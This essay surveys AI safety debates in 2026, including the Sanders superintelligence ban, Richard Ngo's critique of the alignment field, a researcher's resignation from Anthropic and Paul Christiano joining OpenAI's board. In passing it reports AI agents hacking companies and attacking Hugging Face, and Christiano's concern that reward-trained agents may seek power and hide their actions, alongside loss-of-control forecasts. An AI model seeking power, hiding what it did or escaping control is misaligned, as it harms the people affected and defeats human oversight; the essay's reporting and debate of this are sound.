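*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsored by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence surprisingly broadly. It includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so, which is closer to what most people call AGI. It also covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they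 want to ban. People who fear that nobody will recognise the last safe moment may see the low threshold as an advantage, but it gives the bill's opponents an easy argument.

The bill had little chance in the Republican Congress, but Fortune's *"It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'"* (2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. Wu's *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that progressives wanted possible Democratic presidential candidates to make it a priority.

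### Do governments restrain AI or race for it?

In his 2026 history, Richard Ngo says that trying to convince the US government to take AGI much more seriously is one of the strategies likely to repeat the field's earlier mistakes. His worry, which is close to Landau-Taylor's, is that rationalists alerted rich founders to AGI, could not control what the founders did next, and would have even less control over a government.

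A reader of Ngo's history replied that voluntary promises by more careful companies have not restrained labs such as Musk's xAI, and that alerting the government is one of the few ways to deal with such labs. *Today might be my last birthday* gives a practical reason for hope, which is that a few companies dominate the supply chain for AI chips, so the United States, alone or with China, could stop the race. Its author used to ignore governments because they seemed unlikely to act sanely, but now thinks some officials will listen to scientists.

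Whether a warning leads to restraint depends on how much of it the listener accepts. Katja Grace's arms-race game can illustrate this with one addition. In the game, each side stakes ten units of wealth, and building AI costs one. Suppose that AI is decisive with probability *q*, and that decisive AI destroys everyone with probability *p*. If AI is not decisive, the builder loses only the one unit. If the rival doesn't build, building is then worth 10*q*(1 − 2*p*) − 1 units, and not building is worth nothing.

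| What the government believes | *q* | *p* | Value of building alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is probably unimportant | 5% | 10% | −0.6 |
| AI is probably decisive and fairly safe | 80% | 10% | +5.4 |
| AI is probably decisive and very dangerous | 80% | 50% | −1.0 |

The numbers are invented, but they show that a government that accepts only half the warning may be more dangerous than one that never heard it. Even a government that accepts both halves may build AI. If a rival is already building, the government in the last row expects to lose 5 units by joining and 8 by holding back, so it joins. This is a good argument for a treaty, which MIRI insists on, and for explaining AI's danger at least as clearly as its power.

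American policy leaned towards racing before the book came out. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. In July 2025 the Trump administration titled its AI plan *Winning the Race*. Both fit Landau-Taylor's prediction to some extent, but officials who want to beat China can recognise that AI matters without rationalist warnings. The military also has not taken over the leading research from companies.

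There are also signs of restraint, most of them recent. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes the alarm in Congress in September 2026 after people inside Anthropic warned that AI could end humanity. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators from both parties were preparing a safety bill. Sanders heard that AI might be both decisive and deadly and concluded that nobody should build it. But these are mostly words and proposals, and when Sanders unveiled his bill, Trump was resisting calls for more oversight. The politicians who most wanted restraint did not control the executive branch or the armed forces.

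A government also needs some of the same powers to restrain AI development as to race ahead with it. The department that Sanders proposes would monitor frontier AI at every stage of development, and a later administration could use that knowledge and authority to direct the research instead of stopping it. To prevent this, Yudkowsky demanded in 2023 that a halt make no exception for governments or armies, but the published summary of the Sanders bill does not mention the armed forces.

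Warnings probably have less power to backfire now than in 2010. Very few people took AGI seriously then, so persuading one investor or founder could matter a great deal. By 2026 anyone in government could learn how powerful AI was from the companies' products, or from agents that had hacked real businesses. The campaign adds little to that knowledge and more to the understanding that AI may escape everyone's control, which companies and generals have less reason to stress. The campaign can claim less credit for alarming Congress, since the incidents of 2026 might have done so without it.

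Some critics on the left make a different charge. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while technology executives get rich. This may be true of some executives' warnings, but it doesn't fit Sanders well. He tried to stop data centre construction six months before he tried to ban superintelligence, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that he and Bannon had already found common cause in opposing data centres.

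## Summer 2026: Richard Ngo's history of the field's mistakes

Landau-Taylor blamed the people who warned about AI, but in the summer of 2026 Richard Ngo put more of the blame on the people who had tried to make it safe, including himself. Ngo joined DeepMind as a research engineer in 2018, left in 2020 to study philosophy at Cambridge, and went to OpenAI in 2021. By the time Filan (2022) interviewed him in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* about his debate with Yudkowsky, he had also designed a course called AGI Safety Fundamentals. He left OpenAI after his team there dissolved and now describes himself as independent.

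Ngo planned his history, *What just happened?*, as five posts on LessWrong, and two came out that summer. One covers the early rationalists and their dealings with rich and prestigious people, the other alignment researchers' part in building large language models. He promised three more, on recruiting machine learning researchers, the fear of speaking out, and mistakes he thinks the field is making again. These seem not to have appeared by early December, so he has only sketched some of his argument, especially about fear.

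### The charge and its limits

The field aimed at differential progress, but Ngo thinks that it "has mostly pushed the world in the opposite direction" and that some of its members gained a lot of power by doing so. His main evidence is that safety researchers helped scale up language models and build the first chatbots at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

He calls this "pessimization", meaning a tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goal. He chose the word as a counterpart to "optimization". It describes a direction, so people can pessimize without reaching the worst possible result.

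One commenter objected that "pessimization" suggests the field left alignment worse off than if nobody had ever worked on it. The commenter argued that effective altruists would have done more for animals if none of them had worked on AI, but nobody would say they had made animal welfare worse. The commenter thought alignment was further along, for any given level of AI ability, because the field existed. Another reader agreed, but thought safety researchers had probably done worse than they would have by following some obvious alternatives, such as refusing to do capabilities research. The first commenter found this reasonable but still thought "pessimization" was a confusing name for it. This weaker claim is easier to defend, and Ngo agreed with an earlier statement of it.

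Ngo does not claim to know that faster AI has been bad for the world because, he says, he can't reliably predict large-scale consequences. He is confident, however, that people who tend to achieve the opposite of what they intend "can't be trusted with great power", and that neither can a community that fails to hold them to account. He expects a few people's honesty and judgement to matter more in the coming decades than the exact speed of AI.

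Ngo doesn't think alignment researchers are worse than other people, and he considers them more earnest about their effect on the world than any other group of similar size. He strongly blames Musk and Altman for founding OpenAI, but writes mainly about the alignment community because he thinks it can still be saved.

### Jumping down the slippery slope

Ngo's other main concept is "jumping down the slippery slope", by which he means that people decide an outcome is inevitable, so it hardly matters whether they contribute to it, and then become a major force in bringing it about. His central example is Altman's 2015 email to Musk, in which Altman treated AI as unstoppable. Another example he gives is Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI.

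A reader doubted that Altman had made a mistake, believing that he saw a chance to gain power and took it. If so, better reasoning would not have stopped him. Ngo partly agrees, since he thinks many of Altman's instincts are about accumulating power. The concept fits people who sincerely feared AGI better than it fits Altman.

Ngo thinks such people went wrong by asking only what difference their own action would make. An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose three safety-minded teams could release a chatbot in months 30, 31 and 32, and nobody else could release one before month 60. If only the fastest team holds back, the chatbot arrives one month later. If only one of the slower teams holds back, the release date doesn't change. The teams' separate effects add up to one month, but together they bring the chatbot forward by 30 months. Ngo believes something like this happened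 with ChatGPT and its rivals.

He also thinks this kind of reasoning makes it too easy for people to justify work they already want to do, because the future could go in many ways and they can usually find a scenario in which the work helps. He compares such a person to a fund manager who says the stock market is in a bubble but promises to invest clients' money and sell before it bursts. The manager may misjudge the date, and everyone who invests on this basis makes the bubble bigger.

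In a comment, Ngo gave what he called a "very stylized" account of how this happened to alignment. Christiano's early theoretical proposals addressed the hardest parts of the problem directly. His later work on RLHF at OpenAI was meant to make that kind of research possible. Amodei then argued for bigger language models partly because they would help with work like Christiano's. By this stage, building a more powerful model could count as alignment research even if no one used it to work on the hardest parts.

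### Fear and prestige

Weak arguments can survive if nobody challenges them, and Ngo blames the lack of challenge on an "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people" and a habit of assuming that others are sincere. He could find no public criticism of OpenAI that Christiano made while working there. He thinks this silence did harm, because readers who respected Christiano took his reputation as evidence for the company's strategy.

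Ngo says he did no better. He joined OpenAI largely for the money, the prestige and the closeness to power. When Altman told him that faster progress would help safety, he avoided considering that Altman might not mean it. He says Altman's voice and body language signal sincerity so strongly that they create an "earnestness field". When he learned of Altman's plans for chip factories, he was shocked by how completely they contradicted what Altman had told him.

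A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, who started in 2018, added a similar account. The company advised researchers to answer questions about existential risk by saying that such alarm came from science fiction, and then to talk about health or the climate. Changing this advice took months of internal lobbying, and the resistance came from mid-level publicity staff rather than the company's leaders. This is good evidence that people at a lab felt unable to speak freely, but weaker evidence about the rationalists, since many companies control what their staff say in public.

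Ngo's remaining explanation is deference to prestige. He admires the early rationalists for thinking clearly about AGI when academics scoffed at it. Then people in the field began to court successful entrepreneurs, later machine learning researchers, and most recently the US government. He thinks that money and authority went to people who did not yet understand the danger, and that the field changed its research to suit them. When he arrived at DeepMind, most researchers he met thought the company's goal of building AGI was eccentric.

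Ngo contrasts this with *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction that Yudkowsky published online. It carried almost no prestige, but Ngo thinks it was much better at recruiting people who could think clearly about alignment, though he gives no figures. In February, he had already criticised his own part in courting academics, writing in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (Ngo, 2026) that his push for engagement with the concepts of mainstream machine learning had been a significant mistake.

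Some of the people he discusses don't fit this explanation easily. One reader pointed out that Christiano and Jacob Hilton left OpenAI for a small organisation doing theoretical research, which is surprising if they were drawn to power and prestige. Ngo answered that people join a prestigious company, do what their colleagues approve of, and gain less from staying after a few years. That may be true, but an explanation that fits both joining and leaving is hard to test.

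### What Ngo wants people to do instead

Ngo proposes that people choose as if they were deciding for a much larger group. Others may copy them or take their choice as permission, and people who were right to worry about AGI early may have more influence than they realise. He thinks underestimating one's influence is more dangerous than overestimating it. A person who followed this rule would be less likely to take a job at a harmful company to limit the harm, or to join a race because "we're the good guys".

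In the example of the three teams, each team should count the thirty months under the rule. But a team that holds back alone gains a month at most. Wei Dai had raised this difficulty when he discussed investing in Anthropic, because he doubted that people's decisions were linked closely enough. Ngo accepts that people who follow his rule will sometimes give up a real benefit, but thinks they will at least earn trust.

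Another reader applied the same rule and reached the opposite conclusion. This reader argued that if everyone who fears AI refuses to work at the labs, only people without that fear will build it, and they will have less reason to be careful. Choosing for a group therefore doesn't settle what the group should do, because people still have to predict what would happen if everyone followed the policy, and Ngo distrusts that kind of prediction.

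Ngo also wants people who make complicated decisions to say in advance which beliefs those decisions depend on. He thinks they should admit it if events disprove one of those beliefs, and say so publicly if their reasons change. He prefers individuals to do this because nobody in particular has to answer for a group's statement. He argues that if Amodei had publicly explained his intention to keep Anthropic from advancing AI's abilities, employees and outsiders could have responded when the company changed course. Ngo himself says that research is reliably valuable if it aims at deep scientific understanding and the people doing it have high integrity, and he invites readers to hold him to that.

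Finally, Ngo wants honest retrospectives from the people who shaped the field. He gives Christiano some credit for his essay on RLHF but finds it defensive. The closest thing to a retrospective he has found from Geoffrey Irving, who worked on language models at OpenAI and DeepMind, is a post about joining the British government's AI Security Institute. In it, Irving wrote that technical safety work inside labs also speeds up AI, and that he found the arguments for doing it "uneasy to live in day to day". Ngo says that Yudkowsky, Shulman and Karnofsky have written almost nothing of the kind.

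Readers soon challenged Ngo's claim that Amodei would not hold back even the paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve as they grow. One replied that OpenAI had held it back for about six months, and another had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it at all. Ngo retracted the claim, which he had inferred from Amodei's role as the paper's senior author.

Ngo also had trouble following his own advice shortly before the series began. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he describes accepting a job at Resolution, a new alignment organisation where Irving works. Resolution withdrew the offer because it feared that his political opinions would make it harder to hire others. He had written provocative posts on Twitter and prepared a politics course whose topics include racial differences in IQ. Irving told him that equivalent left-wing views would have led to the same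 decision. Ngo criticised the decision, but also said he should never have accepted the job without thinking harder about how Resolution might speed up AI. He often talks about how incentives distort people's judgement, and he admitted that he had failed to allow for this in his own case.

Ngo's proposals leave open how far a person should go to avoid contributing to something that seems inevitable. One reader asked whether worried people should stop using ChatGPT, or dismiss superintelligence as hype in the hope of bursting the investment bubble. The reader thought they shouldn't, but wanted a principle for drawing the line. Another suggested asking a five-year-old, who would say to tell the truth, not hide one's views, and not found a company that builds the dangerous thing. That advice rules out founding a lab more clearly than it rules out anything else in Ngo's history. Introducing Hassabis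 to Thiel, for example, involved neither lying nor founding a company.

### Was MIRI any better at strategy?

Wei Dai wrote the most popular comment on Ngo's first post. He thought Ngo had given too little weight to how bad people, and MIRI in particular, are at strategy and philosophy. Ngo had criticised Karnofsky for eight years of misjudging AGI. Dai wrote that MIRI had spent about as long planning to build a self-improving AI with a small team and perhaps only one philosopher. If Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, it would have been funding that plan.

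Ngo replied that he blamed Karnofsky less for those eight years than for making a very similar mistake straight afterwards. He asked for evidence that MIRI still had its plan in 2016. He also argued that such a plan "failed gracefully", because MIRI meant to solve the theory before building anything. MIRI would do little damage if it never solved the theory, and if it did, its members would understand intelligence far better and be less confused about what to do next.

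Dai's evidence was that MIRI had stated the plan around 2013 and, as far as he could remember or find, did not clearly retract it until much later. A researcher who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 had also told him that it was recruiting people for a serious push towards AGI. He added that by about 2016 MIRI was moving towards a more limited AI that would perform a "pivotal act". The comment frustrated Ngo, who suspected Dai of exaggerating. But *What just happened?* cites Dai for the claim that MIRI had apparently used its pessimism about ordinary deep learning to justify trying to build AGI itself. By then Ngo largely accepted Dai's factual claim, but not his view of how much it mattered.

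MIRI's later history gives both Dai and Ngo some support. In 2017 it began a private search for a new foundation for AI, which fits Dai's account. The project fell apart without producing any powerful system, which fits Ngo's. But the plan would have failed gracefully only if the theory failed. A small, secretive team that believed it had succeeded would have faced the dangers Dai had already described.

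Dai's objection weakens Ngo's contrast between clear-thinking rationalists and effective altruists who followed prestige. MIRI had little prestige and did not defer to academics, yet it adopted a strategy that it later abandoned. If people are bad at this kind of planning, removing fear and deference will help less than Ngo hopes. The objection does not show, however, that safety researchers had no effect on the pace of AI.

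### Was it just easier to make AI more capable?

Another commenter had a simpler explanation for the field's record. They argued that advancing AI's abilities was much easier than advancing alignment, especially while AI was weak, and that drawing attention to AGI was bound to make some people race towards it. If so, perhaps no feasible strategy would have produced a much better ratio of alignment to capabilities, and it is unclear that anyone made a mistake.

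When someone else asked Ngo what that ratio would have been if nobody had publicly attempted alignment research, he said he was mainly using the speed-up as an example, to show people that something was wrong with how the field's leaders made strategic choices. His reply doesn't rebut the commenter's explanation, since a bad ratio isn't evidence of bad choices if every available choice led to one. But the difficulty of alignment can't by itself explain why people who feared AGI did so much capabilities research, because they could have made slow progress on alignment without also scaling up language models.

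A longer argument about the same point began when a reader noted that the people Ngo criticises never said speeding up AI was always wrong. They thought it was bad in itself but that other effects could outweigh it. The reader said Ngo would need to estimate the harms and benefits to show that they failed by their own standards. Ngo answered that he did not feel able to, because their defence depended on guesses about what would otherwise have happened. He pointed instead to signs of rationalisation, such as the fact that Christiano's defence of RLHF had not originally mentioned ChatGPT.

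He proposed that the community treat any appeal to such guesses as rationalisation unless the person making it had shown a lot of integrity, for example by publicly criticising their employer. The reader agreed that rationalisation was common but thought this rule would require too much conformity and exclude many good projects. The reader also thought the field's work did more good than harm by a fair margin, and they didn't settle the matter.

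During this exchange someone told Ngo that Yudkowsky had praised one of the early RLHF papers. Ngo had not known, and said it moved him somewhat towards thinking that the research "was a reasonable bet at the time". Another reader then pointed out that Yudkowsky had particularly liked the measurements of how the method broke down, and that his opinion of RLHF as a whole was unclear. Ngo's first reaction still shows that he was unsure whether the harm from RLHF had been predictable, and it is hard to accuse people of deceiving themselves about a harm they could not have foreseen.

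Sam Marks of Anthropic considered whether the accusation applied to his own career. Ngo had compared the AI race to the years before the First World War, when leaders each had plausible reasons to arm, and together they caused a catastrophe. Marks thought this applied to people who want their favourite lab to win. He compared some safety researchers to medics, or to engineers who make weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that they also make the army more effective.

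Ngo liked the comparison with engineers and extended it. He imagined a peace movement in 1905 whose warnings inspire governments to set up weapons laboratories. Its leaders join the laboratories to make the weapons more accurate, and their success attracts hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. After that, he argued, the movement can no longer distinguish people who are preventing war from people who have found a respectable reason to make weapons. Marks took this to mean that he should stop calling his work "AI safety", and said he preferred to keep out of public disputes between groups. Ngo replied that the label was a side issue and he cared more about whether people could reason in ways that were hard to corrupt. They agreed to continue the discussion in person.

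### Have events vindicated Christiano and Amodei?

One reader defended the approach that Ngo blames most. The reader wrote that Amodei and Christiano's outlook was probably still subtly flawed, but that events had "resoundingly vindicated" it and that technical safety work had become surprisingly good over the past two or three years.

Christiano had argued that people might build "prosaic AGI", which requires no fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. Ngo agrees that this now looks right, and that Christiano was right to expect slower progress than Yudkowsky did. Jan Leike told DeepMind's safety team in 2019 that AGI might be about six years away, and as far as Ngo knows, almost nobody at the company except Legg took that view seriously. Ngo adds in a footnote that Leike and Amodei were right about the direction but wrongly expected AGI to exist by now.

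Ngo answered that a correct forecast does not vindicate a research strategy. Someone can expect companies to build AGI without understanding intelligence and still think that making AGI safe requires understanding intelligence. He believes Christiano overlooked this possibility by treating the study of intelligence as useful mainly to people who wanted to build a different kind of AGI. Ngo also found it bizarre to call technical safety surprisingly good just after AI agents had been hacking companies.

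The reader accepted that the hacking was a serious problem and named some promising research, including singular learning theory (a mathematical account of how neural networks learn) and game theory for many interacting agents. Ngo liked these too, but pointed out that none of them came from the approach the reader was defending or required work on large language models. The reader did not insist that Amodei's approach had been safe, and said that building language models had given people like them a rare chance to shape the world. They would somewhat reluctantly give up that chance if AI would kill everyone, but they were deeply uncertain whether it would. By the end, the two disagreed more about what makes a risk worth taking than about whose forecasts had come true.

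Ngo's alternative has a similar weakness. He thinks agent foundations, the mathematical study of ideal reasoning that MIRI pioneered, is the only part of alignment research that is reliably good to promote. He now works in it and admits that readers could suspect him of promoting his own field, though he was fairly dismissive of it for his first five years in AI safety. A mathematician whose early result contributed to one of the field's best-known papers disagreed with him, enjoying the subject enormously but seeing little connection between it and the AI that companies are now developing.

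Other readers asked why a deep theory of intelligence would not also help people build AI. One noted that expected utility theory, which describes how an ideal agent chooses, arguably contributed to reinforcement learning by making "reward" a meaningful concept. Soares had worried about the same thing in 2018, and MIRI kept its research private partly for that reason. Ngo said he had some intuitions about why theory helps alignment more, but called the problem "a deep gap that I'll need to bridge somehow".

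### Who rewards people for holding back?

Jan Kulveit, who works at the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) in Prague, thought Ngo underestimated how hard it was to act on his advice. At a retreat in early 2023, Kulveit's colleagues discussed how to make language models more capable. They thought the models needed somewhere to write out their thoughts, as people do on paper, and better surrounding software for carrying out tasks. Both ideas seemed like easy ways to advance AI, so the group wrote nothing about them and went back to theory. "The point is you get ~zero credit for steps not taken," Kulveit wrote. He thinks that if ACS had pursued the ideas, it might have grown and made its members richer and better known. Instead it struggled to keep people and find money, although its funding improved in 2026.

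Kulveit applied the point to Ngo's own examples. Ngo praises Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and publicly warned about the danger. Kulveit argued that people listened to Kokotajlo partly because he had worked there, and that a wiser person who had never joined would have had trouble getting noticed. He added that Ngo also owes DeepMind and OpenAI some of his audience and some of the money that lets him choose his own research.

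One commenter said this missed the obvious reason to hold back. The commenter could probably earn ten times as much in capabilities research, but would much rather not die. Kulveit believed some people, perhaps a few dozen of those he knew, could think this way and stay healthy. He expected most others to change their beliefs until the better-paid work seemed harmless or even helpful, so he thought it was better to change the rewards than to rely on self-sacrifice.

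Ngo answered that he was not trying to change most people. He argued that a small group that gives credit for restraint will be more effective in the long run, and can do without members who need status or money. He pointed out that very few people had laid the foundations of the field. He credited ACS as one of the healthiest parts of it, but admitted that he didn't know how much his credit was worth.

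Readers looked for a way to reward restraint and did not find a good one. One suggested that researchers publish a hash of each dangerous idea, which is a short code computed from the text. The hash would not reveal the idea but would let the researcher prove later that they had written it. Someone who had considered this replied that proving an idea was good would take a lot of writing, and perhaps experiments, for work the researcher had decided not to do. Another reader said that anyone can claim to have done nothing, and thought it might be easier to penalise people for harm.

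It is also unclear how much researchers achieve by keeping discoveries quiet. Ngo praised a researcher known as Janus, who knew more than a year before most people that language models do better when asked to reason step by step, and did not publicise it widely. Someone who had urged EleutherAI to keep quiet about the same technique now doubts that this made any difference and is unsure about urging such silence again. Labs have since built models that reason at length before they answer.

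Readers also disagreed about whom the community admires. One complained that it invites former lab employees to give talks and appear on podcasts while ignoring people like Scott Garrabrant, an agent foundations researcher. This reader had searched YouTube for both men and found many appearances by Ngo but only a couple of presentations by Garrabrant. Oliver Habryka replied that among people he knows, having worked on capabilities at a lab counts seriously against someone, and that he would much sooner invite Garrabrant to an event.

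Ngo eventually agreed with Kulveit that readers should be more sceptical of him and the strategies he recommends, because he gained money and prestige from OpenAI before recommending them. When he imagined advising his younger self, he found it hard to see how he could have changed his mind without the money and without first seeing from the inside how prestigious institutions fail.

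## September 2026: joining a lab's board, resigning from a lab

Over two days in September 2026, one researcher left Anthropic because he thought the labs were endangering everyone, and another, who was also very worried, agreed to help oversee OpenAI. People who had spent the summer arguing about Ngo's history now had two new decisions to judge.

### Jacob Coxon resigns

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He had never spoken publicly about his fears before, and he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying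 AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he was leaving the industry.

In his thread, which the Indian news organisation Mathrubhumi reproduced, Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack", its internal chat. He was hopeful that American labs could agree to slow down, especially after AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face, but he thought preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

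He wrote very little about his own part in speeding up AI. He mentioned his pretraining research as a reason to believe him, but did not say whether it had brought the danger closer or whether he regretted it. He came nearest to the subject when he asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", an argument Ngo had criticised all summer.

In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had left two months before he would have owned any of his Anthropic shares, so he had nothing to gain by talking up the company. He still held equity in OpenAI, which would presumably lose value if governments acted on his warning. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared it would have to later. He thought people sometimes used an excessive fear of OpenAI or China to justify pressing on.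 His charge that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly therefore concerned its participation in the race, not any particular misconduct he had witnessed.

### What his colleagues added

Within two days the post had more than 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026), whose reporter complained that it left the public anxious and unsure what to do. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, noted that others had said much the same before. Coxon had probably planned the publicity. The *Wall Street Journal* covered his resignation the same day, and a LessWrong reader inferred that he had found a journalist first and timed his announcement to match the article.

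Two people who still worked at Anthropic then backed him up. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. Sam Marks, who had defended his choice of career to Ngo in August, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. He added that the plan, to the extent there was one, was to make AI systems good enough at alignment to align their successors better than people can align today's models. He said he stayed because he hoped his research would make extinction less likely.

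Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Employees had little to gain commercially from saying such things, so their statements are good evidence of what people inside the company believed, though those beliefs could still be wrong. Elon Musk called the affair a "psy-op", and Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, a hostile essay about the rationalists, argued that the public needs to know about the subculture that produces the loudest warnings. Duncan observed that its alumni work throughout the labs, the safety institutes and the organisations that fund them. People who share a background may be right when they agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers.

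The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the letter with getting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support one bill. Coxon kept campaigning, appearing on PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026) on 17 September, after OpenAI had disclosed six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), he was due to testify on 5 October at a New York City Council hearing on a package of AI bills, at the request of the council's speaker, Julie Menin.

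### "Dear God, Please Do Not Resign In Protest"

Around the time Coxon left, LessWrong users were debating a post with this title. Its author wanted worried employees to stay in their jobs, refuse to do anything harmful and see whether the company fired them. If the company as a whole was doing harm, he thought they should refuse to work at all, for instance until it stopped its training runs.

He argued that firing such a person would seriously harm a lab. The labs' leaders present themselves as thoughtful and sincere, and many of their most talented employees joined for that reason. If the leaders fired a respected colleague for objecting on moral grounds, they would lose the trust of the rest, so he expected them to negotiate. A protester who stayed would also keep the job from going to someone with fewer scruples. And people would believe the protest because it would hurt the protester's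 career, as few labs or investors would want to back somebody who might one day stop work for moral reasons.

Oliver Habryka thought the lab probably wouldn't fire anyone. It could give the protester a harmless job and wait for a mistake that made dismissal look reasonable, whereas a person who resigns can choose when to leave. Other readers worried about how staying would affect the employee. Everyone can see that somebody has left a company, but hardly anyone can check whether an employee is quietly refusing to help, and employees can easily talk themselves into doing a little useful work. One reader compared respectable people who stay at a lab to Lot, whose presence in Sodom kept the city from destruction.

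A former OpenAI employee gave some evidence that refusal can work, saying they had decided on their first day not to work on anything harmful, including capabilities, and had kept the job. But they had an unusually relaxed manager and were already well known in machine learning, and OpenAI's culture was different then. Nobody in the discussion could name a lab that had changed course because an employee refused to work.

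Readers quickly cited Coxon's case against the post's prediction that a firing would make bigger headlines than a resignation. His resignation attracted enormous attention, but this does not show that a firing would have attracted less. The resignation also prompted Hubinger to say publicly what he thought of Anthropic's prospects, a benefit the post's author had not considered.

In *The Singularity Paradox*, the newsletter writer Alberto admired Coxon for leaving but raised a different objection to doing so. He divided the staff of AI companies into those who are afraid of what they are building and those who can't wait to finish it. He argued that as the frightened ones leave, nobody remains to slow the others down. This worry is reasonable for safety researchers, or anyone who can delay a release, but it applies less to Coxon, whose job was to make models more capable. By leaving he took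 a little effort away from that work, at least until Anthropic replaced him.

### Paul Christiano joins OpenAI's board

On 9 September, Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano was joining the board of OpenAI, which he had left in 2021. He had since founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models.

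Christiano gave his reasons on LessWrong. He thought AI might take over all AI research within several months to several years. The automated researchers could then improve their own successors, and after six months they might have made more algorithmic progress than people had since the transformer appeared almost a decade earlier. He believed this would produce superintelligence. Developers were also using reinforcement learning to train AI agents to maximize reward, which might lead the agents to seek power and hide what they had done. He thought recent incidents had shown that this danger was not just theoretical.

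Christiano put the risk of a rapid acceleration in AI's abilities leading to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. He wrote that most people could die if people permanently lost control of a superintelligence, but his figures are not estimates of human extinction. They can't be compared directly with Hubinger's figure, which was for the death of everyone within a decade. They imply that Christiano expects the danger to grow. If the world gets through the first year, the remaining risk is about 11.5 per cent over the following two, or nearly 6 per cent a year. He called the figures a statement of his subjective beliefs and did not claim to have a model behind them.

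Christiano did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make this risk acceptable. He took the position because he believed OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He said that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour they could verify.

### What the committee can do

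The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, gave Christiano a seat on its board and on its Safety and Security Committee. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Readers explained that the foundation owns about 26 per cent of the company but appoints all its directors and can replace them at any time. Altman sits on both boards, which were almost identical before Christiano joined. Only the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, had served on the foundation's board but not the company's.

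On paper, the committee is powerful. In a memorandum with California's attorney general, OpenAI's lawyers agreed that the committee can require safety measures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The foundation must also notify the attorney general before materially changing this authority.

One reader called this a strong point in favour of OpenAI's governance but thought most of the danger comes from training models and using them internally. Christiano's own forecast makes the objection more serious, because AI that automates research could get out of control inside the company before anyone proposes to release it. The power to require safety measures might cover this, but the memorandum explicitly mentions releases but not training runs. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had already begun training a much more powerful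 model, on 28 August.

The appointment also deprives the government of one of its most experienced evaluators, including for other companies' models. Christiano is keeping his government role, but the foundation says he will recuse himself there from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

### Ngo disaffiliates

Ngo wrote that he was "sad and disappointed". He resigned his membership of Constellation, a Berkeley hub for AI safety researchers, because he thought Christiano's outlook had influenced its strategy more than anyone else's. He argued that the field can't reliably do good until it understands how AI companies captured it, and that it has to start by talking honestly about those companies. He took Christiano's new position as a commitment not to do that. He added that safety researchers, including himself and Christiano, had behaved with less integrity as a result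 of working with OpenAI. Ngo had earlier resigned from OpenAI, telling colleagues that after the previous year's events he was less confident of doing any lasting good there, according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*.

Wei Dai was less troubled. He had the impression that Christiano had given up most of his public voice when he joined the government, so Christiano might as well get involved with OpenAI too. Dai thought it was not a bad policy for some thoughtful people to join powerful institutions and talk sense to them, while others stay fully independent and tell the public what they think.

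Dai and Ngo disagree partly about how much Christiano's public voice still mattered. If he had already stopped speaking publicly, the public lost little. But Dai's division of labour also needs enough capable people on the independent side. Someone in the discussion looked for another independent writer who shared Christiano's approach and published as much as he once had, but found nobody who really fitted.

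Readers disagreed about whether the role had already affected his writing. One was amused that he seemed to have softened his tone just after AI agents had been in the news for committing crimes. Another found the announcement stark by his standards, and thought the nearness of the danger might have outweighed any caution he felt as a director. He had, after all, written that OpenAI was not on track. He will find it harder to criticise a particular decision he learned about in a confidential meeting.

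### The agreement of 2021

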